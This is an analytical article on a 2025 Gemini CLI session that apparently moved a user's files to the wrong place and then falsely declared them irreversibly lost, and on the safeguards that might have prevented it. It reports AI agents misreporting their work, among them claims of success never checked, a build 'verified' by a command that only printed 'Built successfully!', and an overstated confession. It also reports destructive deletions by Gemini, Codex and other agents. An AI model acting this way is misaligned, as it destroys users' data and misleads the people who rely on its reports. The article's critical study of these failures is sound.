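
Part of the objection stands. `list_directory` was the obvious tool for looking at a folder, and it worked on the source but not on the destination. This probably explains why the agent checked the source, but not why it treated that check as sufficient.

Another commenter, Pmxi, blamed the request, which he thought broke the rule that an agent should only touch files in the folder where it was started. An agent that followed this rule would have declined to run `mkdir` in the parent folder, or at least asked first. Instead, the agent applied the rule to reading but not to writing, which makes no sense.

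### What the system prompt asked for

The system prompt is the set of instructions that an agent program puts in front of every conversation. Two copies of Gemini CLI's system prompt have been published, one from before Gupta's session and one from after. *System prompt for Gemini CLI* (simonw, 2025) is the June launch version, which Willison extracted and published under his GitHub username. *System Instructions of Gemini CLI as on 29-07-2025* (ksprashu, 2025) is the later copy. The two copies agree on all the instructions discussed here, so Gupta's agent very likely had them too.

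The prompt requires the model to briefly explain the purpose and potential impact of any command that changes files before running it. The model must not ask for permission, because the program shows the user a confirmation dialogue. If the command is particularly likely to change things outside the project directory, and the agent is not running in a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach), the model must also remind the user to consider turning one on.

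All of this happens before the command runs. The prompt also has detailed instructions for what to do afterward, but they are about code. The model should run the project's tests, then its build, linting and type-checking commands, a step marked "VERY IMPORTANT". None of these checks applies to a folder of files that has just been moved.

The prompt requires a true verification read in only one case, which involves Git, a program that records versions of a project's files. After each commit, or saved version, the model must run `git status` to confirm that the commit succeeded. If a commit fails, the model must never work around the problem without being asked. Whoever wrote the prompt therefore knew to ask the model to check its actions and to stop after a failure, both of which would have helped Gupta, but asked for this only with commits. A similar rule for file operations would have required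 the agent to list the desktop's contents after running `mkdir` and to stop when Windows refused to rename the folder.

Several other instructions in the prompt slightly discouraged checking. The model was supposed to give no summary after a file operation unless asked, aim for fewer than three lines of text per reply, and keep going until the request was completely resolved. None of these forbids a check, and the length limit explicitly excludes tool use, so running `dir` would not have counted against it. But a model that has to finish quickly and with little text has less occasion to count the files. Near the end, the prompt also warns against making assumptions, but only about the contents of files, and Gupta's agent made its assumption about a folder's location.

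It is unclear how well the agent followed the rules that did exist. It announced its change of plan after the failed rename, which is at least part of an explanation. The command quoted from the log made a folder outside the project directory, so if the agent was running without a sandbox, it should have given the reminder. No press report or commenter mentions a reminder, but this is weak evidence that the agent omitted it, since people tend not to quote routine warnings. The session record would settle the question.

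The prompt also required absolute paths for the file tools but not for shell commands. If the stray backslashes were the cause, this gap had serious consequences, because `mkdir` would have failed visibly with a full path. The agent had just shown with the rename that it could react to an error.

A model's description of its own rules can sound stricter than the rules are. In a July 2025 conversation published by myersguo in *Gemini CLI, Revealed Extracting System Behavior Through Dialogue*, Gemini CLI responded that it "must be extremely cautious with commands that modify or delete files", but the only duty it then listed was to explain the command before running it. A user reading this might well have expected the agent to check its work afterwards.

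### The same habit in other sessions

Several people in the Hacker News thread had seen related behaviour. Wg0 reported that Gemini models working as agents frequently failed to apply changes they claimed to have made, then apologised and applied them when told. Gpm had seen agents that could not tell whether a terminal command had failed, and others that received output cut too short to be useful. Alienbaby described the opposite error with Claude Sonnet in VS Code, which often missed the output of its own tests, assumed that passing tests had failed and rewrote working code until it managed to read the result.

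Vadansky posted the most instructive example. His agent could not get a program to build properly, declared the build successful, and then "verified" it by running a command that printed "Built successfully!" The command worked, presumably with an exit code of zero. This clearly shows the second fault, in which a true result has no bearing on the claim it is supposed to support.

One commenter, Bionhoward, compared two models on the same problem. He asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Gupta used, to change a folder inside `workspace`, but it kept trying to edit a nonexistent folder of the same name one level up, even after he corrected it. OpenAI's o3 "just used 'ls' a few times" and found the right folder. It succeeded because it looked at the disk, which Gupta's agent failed to do. But this was a single task, and both models are now old.

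These stories show that the fault is not limited to Gupta's session or to Google. They can't show how common it is or whether newer models do better, because people post about the failures and not about the many sessions in which the files arrived safely. A fair test would give each model the same file-moving task many times, in a shell that silently puts the new folder in the wrong place and returns exit code zero, and count how often the model checks the destination before reporting success. A test that only made commands fail would measure the first fault but not the one that most likely affected Gupta's agent.

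Google's developers have since rewritten the system prompt for the Gemini 3 models, keeping the old text for earlier models. The new prompt requires the agent to validate its work through builds, tests and linting before it can finish. This is a stronger requirement than the one Gupta's agent worked under, but the checks are still for code. An agent could pass all of them without listing the folder it had just moved someone's files into.

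## The confession and the explanations written by AI

After its searches failed, the agent printed a message of fewer than a hundred words, which frontpage reproduces in full. It began "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and ended by calling the episode "an unacceptable, irreversible failure". The sentences in between make factual claims, and the agent had much better evidence for some than for others. The last column of the table assumes that Gupta found the files in the root of his `C:` drive, according to the comment quoted on Hacker News.

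| Claim in the confession | What the agent had to go on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The project directory "is now empty" | A listing of that directory | True |
| "I cannot find your files" | Its own failed searches | True |
| `mkdir` "likely failed silently" | A guess from the missing folder | Probably false |
| It had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful | The guess about `mkdir` | False, because the files had moved |
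| The moves sent the files "to an unknown location" | The emptied directory | True |
| Security constraints stopped it searching elsewhere | The limits on its file tools | True of those tools, false of the shell |
| "I have lost your data" | The files' absence from the places it searched | True only in the sense of "mislaid" |
| The failure was "irreversible" | Nothing | False |

The message is inconsistent. The agent wrote that the failed moves had sent the files to an unknown location, but failed moves would have left them where they were. A few sentences later it called the failure irreversible, although files in an unknown location still exist. "Unknown location" was the most accurate description anyone gave of the problem until Gupta looked in the drive root.

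The agent hedged only the claim about `mkdir`, with the word "likely". Even if that guess was correct, it would not establish that the data was gone. The files would also have had to overwrite one another, which the confession doesn't mention. Gupta's blog post added that step afterwards.

Earlier in the session, the agent had treated the job as done. It later declared the files gone for good. It made both mistakes because it never looked in the folder that held the files.

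It would have been worth searching for the folder by name before calling the loss "irreversible". The command `dir /s /b C:\anuraag_xyz*` lists everything on the drive whose name begins with `anuraag_xyz`. It contains no quotation marks, so the suspected quoting fault could not have affected it. If the new folder was in the drive root under its intended name, the command would have printed its path.

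In an accurate message, the agent would have told Gupta that the commands had returned no visible error, that the folder was not on the desktop and that it did not know where the files were. A user is more likely to look for the files after reading that than after reading the word "irreversible".

In the comments under Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, one reader called the agent's apology "pretty impressive", and another thought that admitting the failure made the agent more conscientious than many humans. We tend to believe people who confess because they usually risk something by confessing, such as a job or a reputation. The model risked nothing comparable, so its confession was no better evidence than its earlier assumption that the moves had worked. A third reader objected that it had "just strung together words that the user wanted to hear". Gupta can't have wanted to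 hear that his files were gone, but the objection is right that a model can write a fluent apology without knowing what happened.

### Dishonesty, carelessness or plain error

In its message, the agent appealed to a standard of care by calling its work "gross incompetence" and the result "unacceptable". It also presented the message as a candid report, writing "My review of the commands confirms". It is therefore fair to ask whether the agent broke principles it professed.

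The argument that the agent was dishonest starts with its supposed review of the log. Nothing in the log, as far as anyone has described it, confirmed that `mkdir` had failed. The sentence about security constraints is worse. In it, the agent presented a limit on its file tools as a limit on itself, although one of its own commands had listed the desktop. This left Gupta with the impression that the agent had done everything it could.

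The case for plain error is that lying requires an intention to deceive. Johnisgood made this argument on frontpage, saying that a language model has no goals, beliefs or awareness, and "intends" something only the way a thermostat tries to keep a room warm. Another commenter, recursive, replied that models can have objectives which deception sometimes advances, and that we need some word for this, so "lying" will do. Even by this looser definition, it is hard to find a lie here, because telling Gupta that his intact files were gone advanced no objective that anyone has identified.

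An honest speaker doesn't say what he believes to be false, and he doesn't claim to know more than he does. A text log can't establish whether the confession was honest in the first sense, because that depends on what, if anything, the model believed. Comparing the confession with the text the model had received shows that it wasn't honest in the second sense. "Careless" is probably the best word for the agent's conduct, though the sentence about security constraints comes closest to a misleading excuse.

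Somehnguy, another commenter, drew a stronger conclusion from similar apologies. When he challenges a model about a command it made up, it agrees that the command doesn't exist, "so it already knew". But that agreement doesn't show the model already knew, because the challenge becomes part of the conversation, and models often apologize after an objection whether or not it is correct. Gupta's missing folder probably also prompted the model to write about failure, and the model then supplied a cause.

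### The analysis that Gupta published

Gupta's blog post contained a second explanation, longer and more technical than the confession. In a note before it, which godelski quoted on Hacker News, Gupta wrote, "I have almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works." He said that AI had helped him analyse the failure and write it up, and he invited experts to tell him whether the explanation was accurate.

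Several readers had noticed the AI writing without the note. Accelbred thought the post read like text from Claude, and evertedsphere enjoyed the idea of a model writing a complaint about data loss caused by a model. Magicalist warned of the dangers of having "what reads like ChatGPT" write a post-mortem. Crazygringo was so puzzled by the mistaken claim that `move` renames files within the original directory that he opened a terminal to check.

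In the retraction that suttontom quoted, Gupta blamed Gemini CLI's replies and the later "analysis" (his quotation marks) by Gemini and Claude for misleading him. He doesn't say what he gave the two models to read. If it was the session record, it already contained the confession and its guess about `mkdir`. The published analysis builds on the same guess, so the models may well have treated the agent's speculation as a finding.

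Somehnguy had asked whether a second model could check the first one's output. Gupta had in effect tried this, with one model from the same company and one from a competitor, and became more confident in a false story. A second model is a poor check if it has only the first one's text. A listing of the `C:` drive would have been independent evidence.

Godelski found it strange that writing such a note did not make Gupta distrust the tools. He suspects that training models on human preferences teaches them to make errors as invisible as possible, whereas a good tool makes its errors obvious. The confession is an awkward example for him because it was conspicuous. It drew attention to an error that probably hadn't happened and away from the actual one.

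Gupta deserves some credit for disclosing the AI's help and asking for corrections. He got them in the same thread, but by then his blog post had already concluded that the practical lesson was to pay for Claude.

### Asking a model why it acted

That preference for Claude started an argument. Dkersten replied that Claude had deleted some of his files the same day. While working through a to-do list, it had repeated an item he had already ticked off, beginning by clearing out a directory of database code. When he asked why, it apologised and said it had thought the task still needed doing and had deleted the files because they were already there.

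Chowells asked what the point of such a question was. He argued that these tools are incapable of metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking, so they can only play the part of a human answering the question. He said the answer won't help anyone predict what the tool does next.

Gpm agreed about metacognition but thought the question useful anyway, because a model can reread its context window, the text of the conversation so far. Some programs hide part of that text from the user, so the model can see more of what happened than the user can. The text is also long, and a model can read it faster than a person. Gpm mostly wanted to find faults in the tooling, such as an attached file that the editor never sent.

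Ilikepi, one of two people who pressed him, found it bizarre to ask the AI that produced a bad result to diagnose it from the same text. Gpm answered that choosing an action and explaining it afterwards are different tasks that can fail in different ways. He quoted a session in which Claude set out to remove one function but deleted the whole source file, then noticed the mistake without prompting and restored the file. He added that the command Claude used to restore it was wrong in principle and worked only because he had told Claude to save a version after every command.

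Nullc suggested writing a fake conversation in which the model does something odd, then asking it why. He said the model will invent a reason for an act it never performed, for instance that it was testing whether you were paying attention. Anyone can try this, and it is a good test of whether the explanation comes from a memory of the act. It is a weaker objection to gpm's view, because gpm never claimed that the model remembers anything. In his last reply, gpm described the model as no better than himself at reading the log, only quicker, and he treats a surprising answer as a reason to investigate.

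*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) supports chowells's point about the word "why". The researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

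In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to questions and looked at the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these. This is closer to Gupta's case because the model could reread the hint in the text, yet its account of its reasoning usually left it out.

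The agent's stated confidence is no better guide to whether its claims were correct. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that suggests chatbots can't always judge how sure they should be, but that an admission of low confidence is a good sign that the answer is unreliable. The confession fits this fairly well. The claim that the agent marked as "likely" was probably wrong, and so was the unhedged "irreversible". A hedge is therefore a reason for doubt, though unhedged claims can also be wrong. The study examined confidence in answers, not explanations of past acts, so it is weaker evidence here than the two experiments on Claude.

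Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) also notes that text generation is partly random, so a model may describe its own abilities differently each time someone asks, even in identical words. A simple check is to ask for the explanation several times in separate copies of the conversation. If the stated cause changes from one copy to the next, none of the answers deserves much trust. Agreement would prove little, though, since a model can repeat the same plausible mistake.

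None of this refutes gpm's narrower claim that a model can find things in a log. The wording of the request probably matters a lot. "Why did you delete my files?" presupposes a deletion, and a model that accepts the premise will look for what caused it. If the user instead asks for a list of every command with its output and exit code, those facts are in the log, and the user can check them line by line. In Gupta's case, such a list might have shown a `mkdir` that returned zero, which alone would have undermined the confession, though the list would not have shown where the files were.

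Herbst, who uses Claude, has tried making this a routine. He asks Claude why it did something stupid, then has it write a lesson into the instruction file it reads at the start of each session. He reports mixed results and says the model becomes less predictable as these notes pile up. Some of the notes presumably addressed causes the model had made up.

### Gemini's self-reproach

The tone of the confession was not unusual for Gemini in the summer of 2025. In the thread on frontpage, wrs contrasted the chirpy Claude Sonnet 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Gupta used, which sounded to him as if Eeyore, the gloomy donkey in *Winnie-the-Pooh*, had supplied its training feedback. He quoted it as writing "I have wasted your time" and concluding that its contributions had only made things worse. Antonvs collected apologies from a single session, escalating from "My apologies for the repeated missteps"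 to "I am beyond embarrassed". He had typed nothing after his first request, so the model was not responding to an angry user.

A few people liked the confession. Krick called the lines wrs had quoted the most honest and sensible self-evaluation he had seen from a language model. But Gemini models could also be stubborn when they were wrong. Poszlem asked Gemini to read a postcard his late grandfather had written in Polish. Gemini identified the language as Romanian, stuck to this after he corrected it, and eventually accused him of trying to mislead it. Evidently, neither contrition nor confidence was a reliable sign of whether Gemini had made a mistake.

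Gemini criticized itself much more harshly in other sessions. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini Reportedly Exhibits Repetitive Self-Deprecating Responses Attributed to Bug* dates them to between June and early August 2025. In the best-known example, Gemini was failing at a coding task and called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and all possible and impossible universes. It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, by PC Gamer's count.

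Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied on X on 7 August. He called the problem "an annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix, and added that "Gemini is not having that bad of a day". According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the company was still working on a full fix and had made updates in the meantime. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* noted that Google gave no further details.

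A looping bug explains why a model repeats a sentence 86 times, but not why the sentence is "I am a disgrace". Part of the reason may be that the model generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies, so one apology makes another more likely. antonvs's session looks like an example. Google has not publicly explained what in the model's training produces the first apology. Kilpatrick's explanation doesn't cover Gupta's confession, because he was replying to a different post and the confession was a single short message with no repetition. Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment on Gupta's case before publication.

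Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reports that when users asked Gemini itself, it replied that it had no feelings and that the behavior was just a bug. This may be correct, but it is another self-report, and a model has no obvious way to inspect itself for bugs. Gemini could have picked up the word "bug" from news coverage.

Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* describes a user's screenshot from June 2025 in which Gemini called itself a fool that "can no longer be trusted" and then deleted the code files it had made. TechRadar quotes what seems to be the same message, in which Gemini announces the deletion of the entire project and recommends finding "a more competent assistant". If the screenshot is genuine, Gemini's harsh judgment of its own work led it to destroy that work, which is worse than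 anything Gupta's agent did to his files.

Pona-a objected on Hacker News for a different reason, finding something "unintentionally manipulative" in software that reports a failure in the language of distress. He pointed out that a compiler doesn't present its errors like a person close to a breakdown, and was surprised that training on human feedback had either left the habit alone or strengthened it. In his view the model is performing for sympathy, which will harden people to real anguish. A4ET8a8uTh0_v2 wondered whether the manipulation was unintentional, since companies may be testing which personalities users like.

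The language does get some sympathy, though nobody has shown that the model uses it for that purpose. One commenter felt sorry for "poor Gemini" after reading about Gupta's case, then wondered whether the model had learned to provoke that feeling. An X user wrote in June 2025 that he was getting concerned about the welfare of AI. For Gupta, the more serious effect was on his judgement of the facts. Words like "catastrophically" and "unacceptable" made the failure sound severe, and he had no reason to think that the agent would exaggerate its own fault.

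In *Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive C:/*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a later Google agent destroyed the contents of his drive and then wrote a similar confession. The agent took full responsibility for "this unprecedented disaster" and said it felt useless because it couldn't undo the "irreparable damage". In the same message, it advised him to look for synced copies in OneDrive and run recovery software, since the data was probably still on the disk.

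## Which safeguards could have stopped it

In July 2025, Gemini CLI had an approval prompt, a limit on its file tools, an optional sandbox and an optional checkpoint feature. Gupta could also have protected his files with version control or a backup. The table shows what each would have done about the agent's `mkdir` and `move` commands, assuming the files went to a folder in `C:\`.

| Safeguard | In Gemini CLI at the time | In Gupta's session | Effect on `mkdir` and `move` |
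|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | On by default | Probably on | Showed him commands that looked right |
| Project limit | Always on, for file tools only | On | None |
| Sandbox | Off by default | Off | Probably an error at `mkdir` |
| Checkpoints | Off by default | Unknown | Probably none |
| Version control | Not part of the program | Unknown | Could restore committed files if the history survived |
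| Backup | Not part of the program | Unknown | Could restore files as of the last backup |

The details of the first four come from a set of Gemini CLI documentation pages that begins with Google's *Troubleshooting Guide*. The pages are undated, but a sample checkpoint in them is dated 22 June 2025, so they are evidently from about that time.

### Approval prompts

Before a tool changed files or ran a shell command, Gemini CLI showed the user the tool and its arguments and waited for approval. Users could start the program with `--yolo` to approve every tool call automatically, or use the `autoAccept` setting to automatically approve only calls that the program classified as safe, such as reading a file.

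The public accounts don't mention whether Gupta saw the prompts, but he probably did. According to Google, `--yolo` also turned on the sandbox by default, and a sandbox on Windows would have run the commands in Linux. Gupta's agent seems to have used `cmd.exe` and reached his real disk, so the sandbox was off, and `--yolo` probably was too, though he could have changed the two settings separately. He may also have approved a whole type of command. The prompt for tools from outside servers offered to allow a tool from then on, and the shell prompt may have had a similar choice.

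If Gupta read the approval prompt for the new folder, he saw the command as the model had written it, `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. If stray backslashes redirected the command, they did so after he approved it. An experienced user might have asked why the new folder was going one level up. Gupta said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line, so he had little reason to object.

In the Hacker News thread, flashgordon recommended reviewing every command and never accepting automatically, and claimed to be ten times as productive even so. Theshrike79 replied that nobody has time for that. Gupta's session had only a handful of commands, so reviewing them would have taken little time, but it would not have revealed the fault.

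Other commenters preferred to block dangerous commands outright. Kissgyorgy has a rule that stops Claude Code from running anything that starts with `rm`, the Linux command for deleting files. The equivalent in Gemini CLI was a line in the settings file:

```json
{ "excludeTools": ["run_shell_command(rm)"] }
```

Blocking deletion commands would not have stopped the agent, because neither `mkdir` nor `move` is a deletion command. Gupta would have had to block `move` by name, which few people would think to do. Google also warned that the block list relied on simple string matching, was easy to bypass and was "not a security mechanism". It recommended `coreTools`, a list of the commands the agent may run. If Gupta had allowed only `git` and `npm`, as in one of Google's examples, the program would have refused both `mkdir` and `move`, but it also could not have done the job he wanted.

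### The project limit

Gemini CLI's file tools worked only inside the project directory, "for security". The editing tool, for example, failed if the model gave it a path outside that directory.

The shell tool had no such limit on the paths inside a command. Its documented checks split a chain of commands into parts and compared the start of each part with the allowed and blocked lists, but did not cover where a command would write. Gupta's files left the project directory without any refusal, which confirms this.

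A simple check for paths outside the project would have been enough in Gupta's case. It would have found that `..` led to the desktop, and could have refused the command or warned him. The agent might then have made a subfolder in the project directory, which was probably what he wanted. A complete check would be hard to build. A program can work out where `mkdir "..\new folder"` points, but `cd .. && mkdir new` contains no outside path after `mkdir`, and the paths a script uses may not appear in the command at all.

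Pmxi argued that Gupta's request itself "clearly violates this intended barrier", which is true of only part of it. Renaming the project directory does change something outside it, because a folder's name is recorded in its parent folder. Moving the existing files to `anuraag_xyz project` doesn't, if that is a subfolder. The agent failed to rename the directory, then unnecessarily went outside it to move the files.

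Pmxi also pointed out that Claude Code asks whether you trust a folder before it starts work there, while Gemini CLI would open in his root directory without asking. A trust prompt is a sensible protection against hostile files in a folder someone else made, but it would not have helped Gupta, who would have trusted a folder of his own experiments.

### The sandbox

On a Mac, Gemini CLI could use macOS's built-in sandbox, which by default blocked writing outside the project directory. On Windows, the documented sandboxing method was a container, a small Linux system with its own disposable disk, which required a separate program such as Docker or Podman.

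Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether the sandbox was on by default. One page describes the container as "the default way" to run tools that might have side effects, while the configuration page describes sandboxing as disabled by default. The configuration page is almost certainly right, because it also lists the setting's default value as `false`, and Gupta's commands ran on his real disk.

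With the sandbox on, the agent would have used a Linux shell, so the suspected quoting fault in `cmd.exe` could not have occurred. The agent would probably have tried `mkdir "../anuraag_xyz project"`. According to Google, trying to write outside the project in a sandbox typically produces "Permission denied" or "Operation not permitted". The agent had reacted sensibly when the rename failed, so it might well have stopped or chosen a subfolder after this error.

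If the container had allowed the new folder, the folder would have been on the container's disk, not Gupta's, and the next command would have moved his files there. Google's sample command removes the container on exit, and Docker deletes the container's disk with it, so the files would have been lost rather than misplaced. Hoherd recommended `docker diff`, which lists what has changed on a container's disk. It would have shown the stray folder if Gupta had run it before closing the session.

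Willison wrote in the thread that running agents where their mistakes don't matter is one of the most important skills for using them. He had tried Docker, Apple's containers and GitHub's online workspaces, and thought they worked well but were not at all obvious to inexperienced users. Gupta, a product manager trying out the tool, was the kind of user least likely to have set one up.

### Checkpoints

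Gemini CLI could save checkpoints that let the user return a project to an earlier state. Each checkpoint contained a snapshot of all the project's files, the conversation so far and the tool call that was about to run. The program kept the snapshots in a hidden Git repository in the user's home folder, separate from any repository in the project. The command `/restore` listed the checkpoints, and adding a checkpoint's name restored its files and conversation. The feature was off unless the user started the program with `--checkpointing` or changed a setting.

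It is less clear which tools triggered a checkpoint, but shell commands almost certainly did not. Google's introduction describes a snapshot before "any file modifications" by AI-powered tools, which ought to include `move`, but the only tools it gives as examples are `write_file` and `replace`, which edit one file at a time. A checkpoint's name also typically combined the time, the tool and the file the tool was about to modify, and a command like `move *` has no single file to name.

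If so, `--checkpointing` would not have saved a snapshot when the agent moved Gupta's files, because it moved them with shell commands. The flag would have helped only if the agent had edited a file earlier in the session. That edit would have triggered a snapshot of the whole project, and `/restore` would have brought back every file, wherever the originals had gone.

Anyone using that version with checkpoints on could get a backup by asking the agent to create a short text file before it moves anything, then approving the edit. The snapshot would cover the whole project, not just the new file. This is clumsy, and a user who knows to do it would probably copy the folder instead.

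### Version control and backups

No account mentions whether `claude-code-experiments` was a Git repository. Saris, another commenter, suspected that Gupta had neither a repository nor a backup, and Gupta's reaction to the missing files makes this plausible.

If the project had been in Git, `git restore .` would have brought back every committed file after the first move. In `cmd.exe`, `move *` leaves subfolders behind, including the hidden `.git` folder that holds the project's history. But the agent then moved the subfolders one by one. If it had moved `.git` too, the history would have gone to the same unknown place as the files.

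One commenter, SAI_Peregrinus, warned that a model can destroy `.git` as easily as any other folder, and suggested running the agent as a separate user with permission to edit only certain files. Another, Buserror, automatically sends his work to another location and backs everything up at regular intervals. An agent can also misuse Git without deleting `.git`. When Faark asked his agent to fix a commit containing unrelated files, it ran `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which discards the latest commit along with any uncommitted changes. He knew Git well enough to find the discarded commit, but a beginner might not have found it.

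A backup outside the agent's reach avoids these problems. Layer8 mentioned File History, a Windows feature that keeps earlier versions of files, and thekevan syncs his development folders with an online storage service. Syncing protects less because it also copies deletions, though thekevan's service keeps older versions. Saris thought recovering a few accidentally wiped files should take two minutes.

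With a backup, Gupta would have lost only the work done since the last copy, whether his files were overwritten, deleted or moved to `C:\`. The backup would also have given him good reason to doubt the agent's word "irreversible".

### Confinement or undo

Daxfohl argued that a sandbox alone would not have helped, because the files had disappeared from inside the project folder. He wanted a reliable way to reverse any sequence of changes and big warnings before any command that could not be undone.

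He was probably wrong about Gupta's case, because the files disappeared when the agent moved them out of the project, which a sandbox is supposed to prevent. But he is right in general. A sandbox has to let the agent change the project's files, or the agent can't do any work, so a command that deletes all of them would run normally. One poster in the Cursor forum's *Agent wiped D* thread makes a similar concession about Cursor, whose commands are meant to stay in the starting folder, writing that the worst outcome is then the loss of a single project. That loss would still be serious for a user with one important project and no copy.

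Restoring a project snapshot undoes changes only within the project, so it wouldn't bring back a user's photographs if an agent deleted them from another folder. Daxfohl himself added that closing a security hole doesn't recover information that has already leaked.

Undo would have been the better choice for someone in Gupta's position. Everything at risk was in one folder, which takes seconds to copy, and a copy can restore the files even when nobody understands what went wrong. Users whose agents can reach the rest of the disk also need confinement.

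### Commands that fail safely

HocusLocus had trained himself to always end a destination folder with a backslash, and he blamed the agent's command for leaving it out. In `move a.txt "..\new folder"`, the shell treats `new folder` as a new file name if no such folder exists. With a backslash at the end, the name can only mean a folder, so the command stops with an error if the folder is missing.

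This protects against a missing folder, but not against a path that leads to the wrong one. The table compares how several commands handle both cases.

| Command | If the folder is missing | If the path leads to the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| `move a.txt "..\new folder"` | Renames the file to `new folder` | Moves the file there |
| `move a.txt "..\new folder\"` | Stops, and the file stays | Moves the file there if the folder exists |
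| `mkdir "..\new folder" && move * "..\new folder\"` | Makes it first, and moves nothing if that fails | Makes the folder there and moves the files into it |
| `mv -t "../new folder" *` (Linux) | Stops, and the files stay | Moves the files there if the folder exists |
| `robocopy . "..\new folder" /E` | Makes it and copies everything | Copies everything there, and the originals stay |

The `&&` in the third row runs the second command only if the first returns exit code zero. In the fourth row, the `-t` option makes `mv` treat the name after it as a folder, never as a new file name. On Linux, `--no-clobber` stops `mv` from replacing an existing file. On Windows, `/-Y` makes `move` ask before replacing one, even in a batch file. An agent may be unable to answer, and Google warned that commands waiting for input can hang, but a command that hangs at this prompt hasn't overwritten the file.

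If the misplaced-files account is right, Gupta's folder existed in the wrong place, so neither a trailing backslash nor `&&` would have stopped the moves. Only the safeguard in the last row, copying the files, checking the copy and then deleting the originals, would have kept his files where they were. This is slower, but a mistake in the destination does no harm until the originals are deleted. An agent using `robocopy` needs to know that it returns exit code 1 after a successful copy.

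Furyofantares avoids spaces in file and folder names, though he thought the space "didn't contribute to any issues here". If the quoting conjecture is right, the space did contribute, and the folder would have been created on the desktop if its name had contained no spaces.

### Gemini CLI and its rivals in 2026

Gemini CLI still asks for permission before it runs shell commands or edits files, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT. It now also has something like the trust question that pmxi missed. In a folder the user has not marked as trusted, it runs in a "safe mode" with some features turned off.

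Approving commands permanently has become easier. *"Failed to persist policy" error despite correct permissions* (GitHub, 2026), a bug report from February, describes a user who chose "allow for all future sessions" for a shell command, but the program failed to save the choice. When the option works, it saves a lot of clicking, but a user who has permanently allowed `move` will not see the next `move` command before it runs.

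The sandbox is still a separate option. openports.pl's *The sysutils/gemini-cli port*, a listing for the OpenBSD operating system, notes that `--sandbox` in version 0.57.0 needs an additional Docker package. Therefore, someone who repeats Gupta's request without setting up a sandbox still depends mainly on the approval prompt.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a worse problem in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux found that this happened most often when users gave Codex full access and ran it without a sandbox or auto review, an automatic check on the agent's actions. The model tried to use `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, for a temporary folder, and deleted the real home folder by mistake.

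Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but the mistake is easy to make in a Linux or Mac shell:

```
HOME=/tmp/test some-program
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME` only while `some-program` runs. By the second line, `$HOME` is the user's own home folder again, so `rm -rf` deletes it and everything in it. As in Gupta's session, on the misplaced-files account, the command is valid but doesn't act on the intended location. Unlike `move`, which only puts files somewhere else, `rm` destroys them.

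A sandbox that blocked writes outside the project would have stopped the deletion, and a checkpoint of the project would not have undone it. Sottiaux works for the company that makes Codex, so he has some reason to stress settings that users had changed. But he didn't claim that full access explained every case, and his account of the error is specific enough for others to test.

In the Cursor case, the user confirmed that the agent had run its delete command automatically. The reply on the Cursor forum advised him to keep command review on, check `rmdir`, `rm` and `del` before confirming them, and keep backups. This is good advice for deletions, but Gupta could have reviewed commands as it recommends and still approved `mkdir` and `move`.

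## How the case was reported and recorded

Gupta brought the story to a wider audience by submitting his blog post to Hacker News under the title "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files". The thread had 304 points, the site's count of votes, when frontpage copied it. Despite the title, he had seen an empty project directory and a desktop without the new folder, not the deletion itself.

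On 24 July 2025 Slashdot quoted the new Ars Technica article at length, and two days later it ran Mashable's version as a separate story. One reader noticed the repeat and counted 37 hours between the two. Another attributed it to "multiple incidents in recent days", although both stories were about the same missing folder.

### What the reporters had to go on

The table leaves out Slashdot, which only reprinted the others.

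| Account | Evidence | Test of the commands | Reply from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News thread | Gupta's blog post and session record | One commenter moved a single file on Windows | None |
| Ars Technica, 24 July | Gupta's own account | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Mashable, 25 July | Gupta's post, and his confirmation that he wrote it | None mentioned | Asked, with no answer before publication |
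| WinBuzzer, dated 25 July or later | Gupta's post | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Ars Technica probably didn't speak to Gupta, since the passage that Slashdot quotes calls him a user "who goes by 'anuraag' online" and gives no surname or employer. The same passage presents his theory of the `move` command as a fact about Windows. Anyone with a Windows computer could have checked this by running `move *` on a few test files, with a folder that didn't exist as the destination. One Slashdot reader raised a related doubt, warning against the `/y` option, which makes `move` replace files without asking.

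Mashable did the most reporting and confirmed who wrote the post, but that doesn't show that the post's claims are true. None of these accounts mentions asking the writer whether he had searched the rest of his drive.

The reports also became less cautious as the story spread. Mashable's opening presents the deletion as something "a GitHub user claims". WinBuzzer wrote that the error had "irrevocably destroyed his files" and that everything but the last file was "permanently deleted". By 28 July, LatestLY had changed Gupta's occupation to software developer and reported that the chatbot refused a direct command before deleting the files. The only event in the session that might resemble such a refusal is the rename that Windows blocked.

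An undated post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, has a full title that describes an "unprompted" deletion aimed at the folders of a competitor's AI. The folder has the same name as Gupta's, so the post is probably a retelling of his case, but Gupta had asked for the move. When another user suggested sharing screenshots and logs with the developers, the poster replied in capitals that the machine wasn't theirs.

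### The Replit comparison

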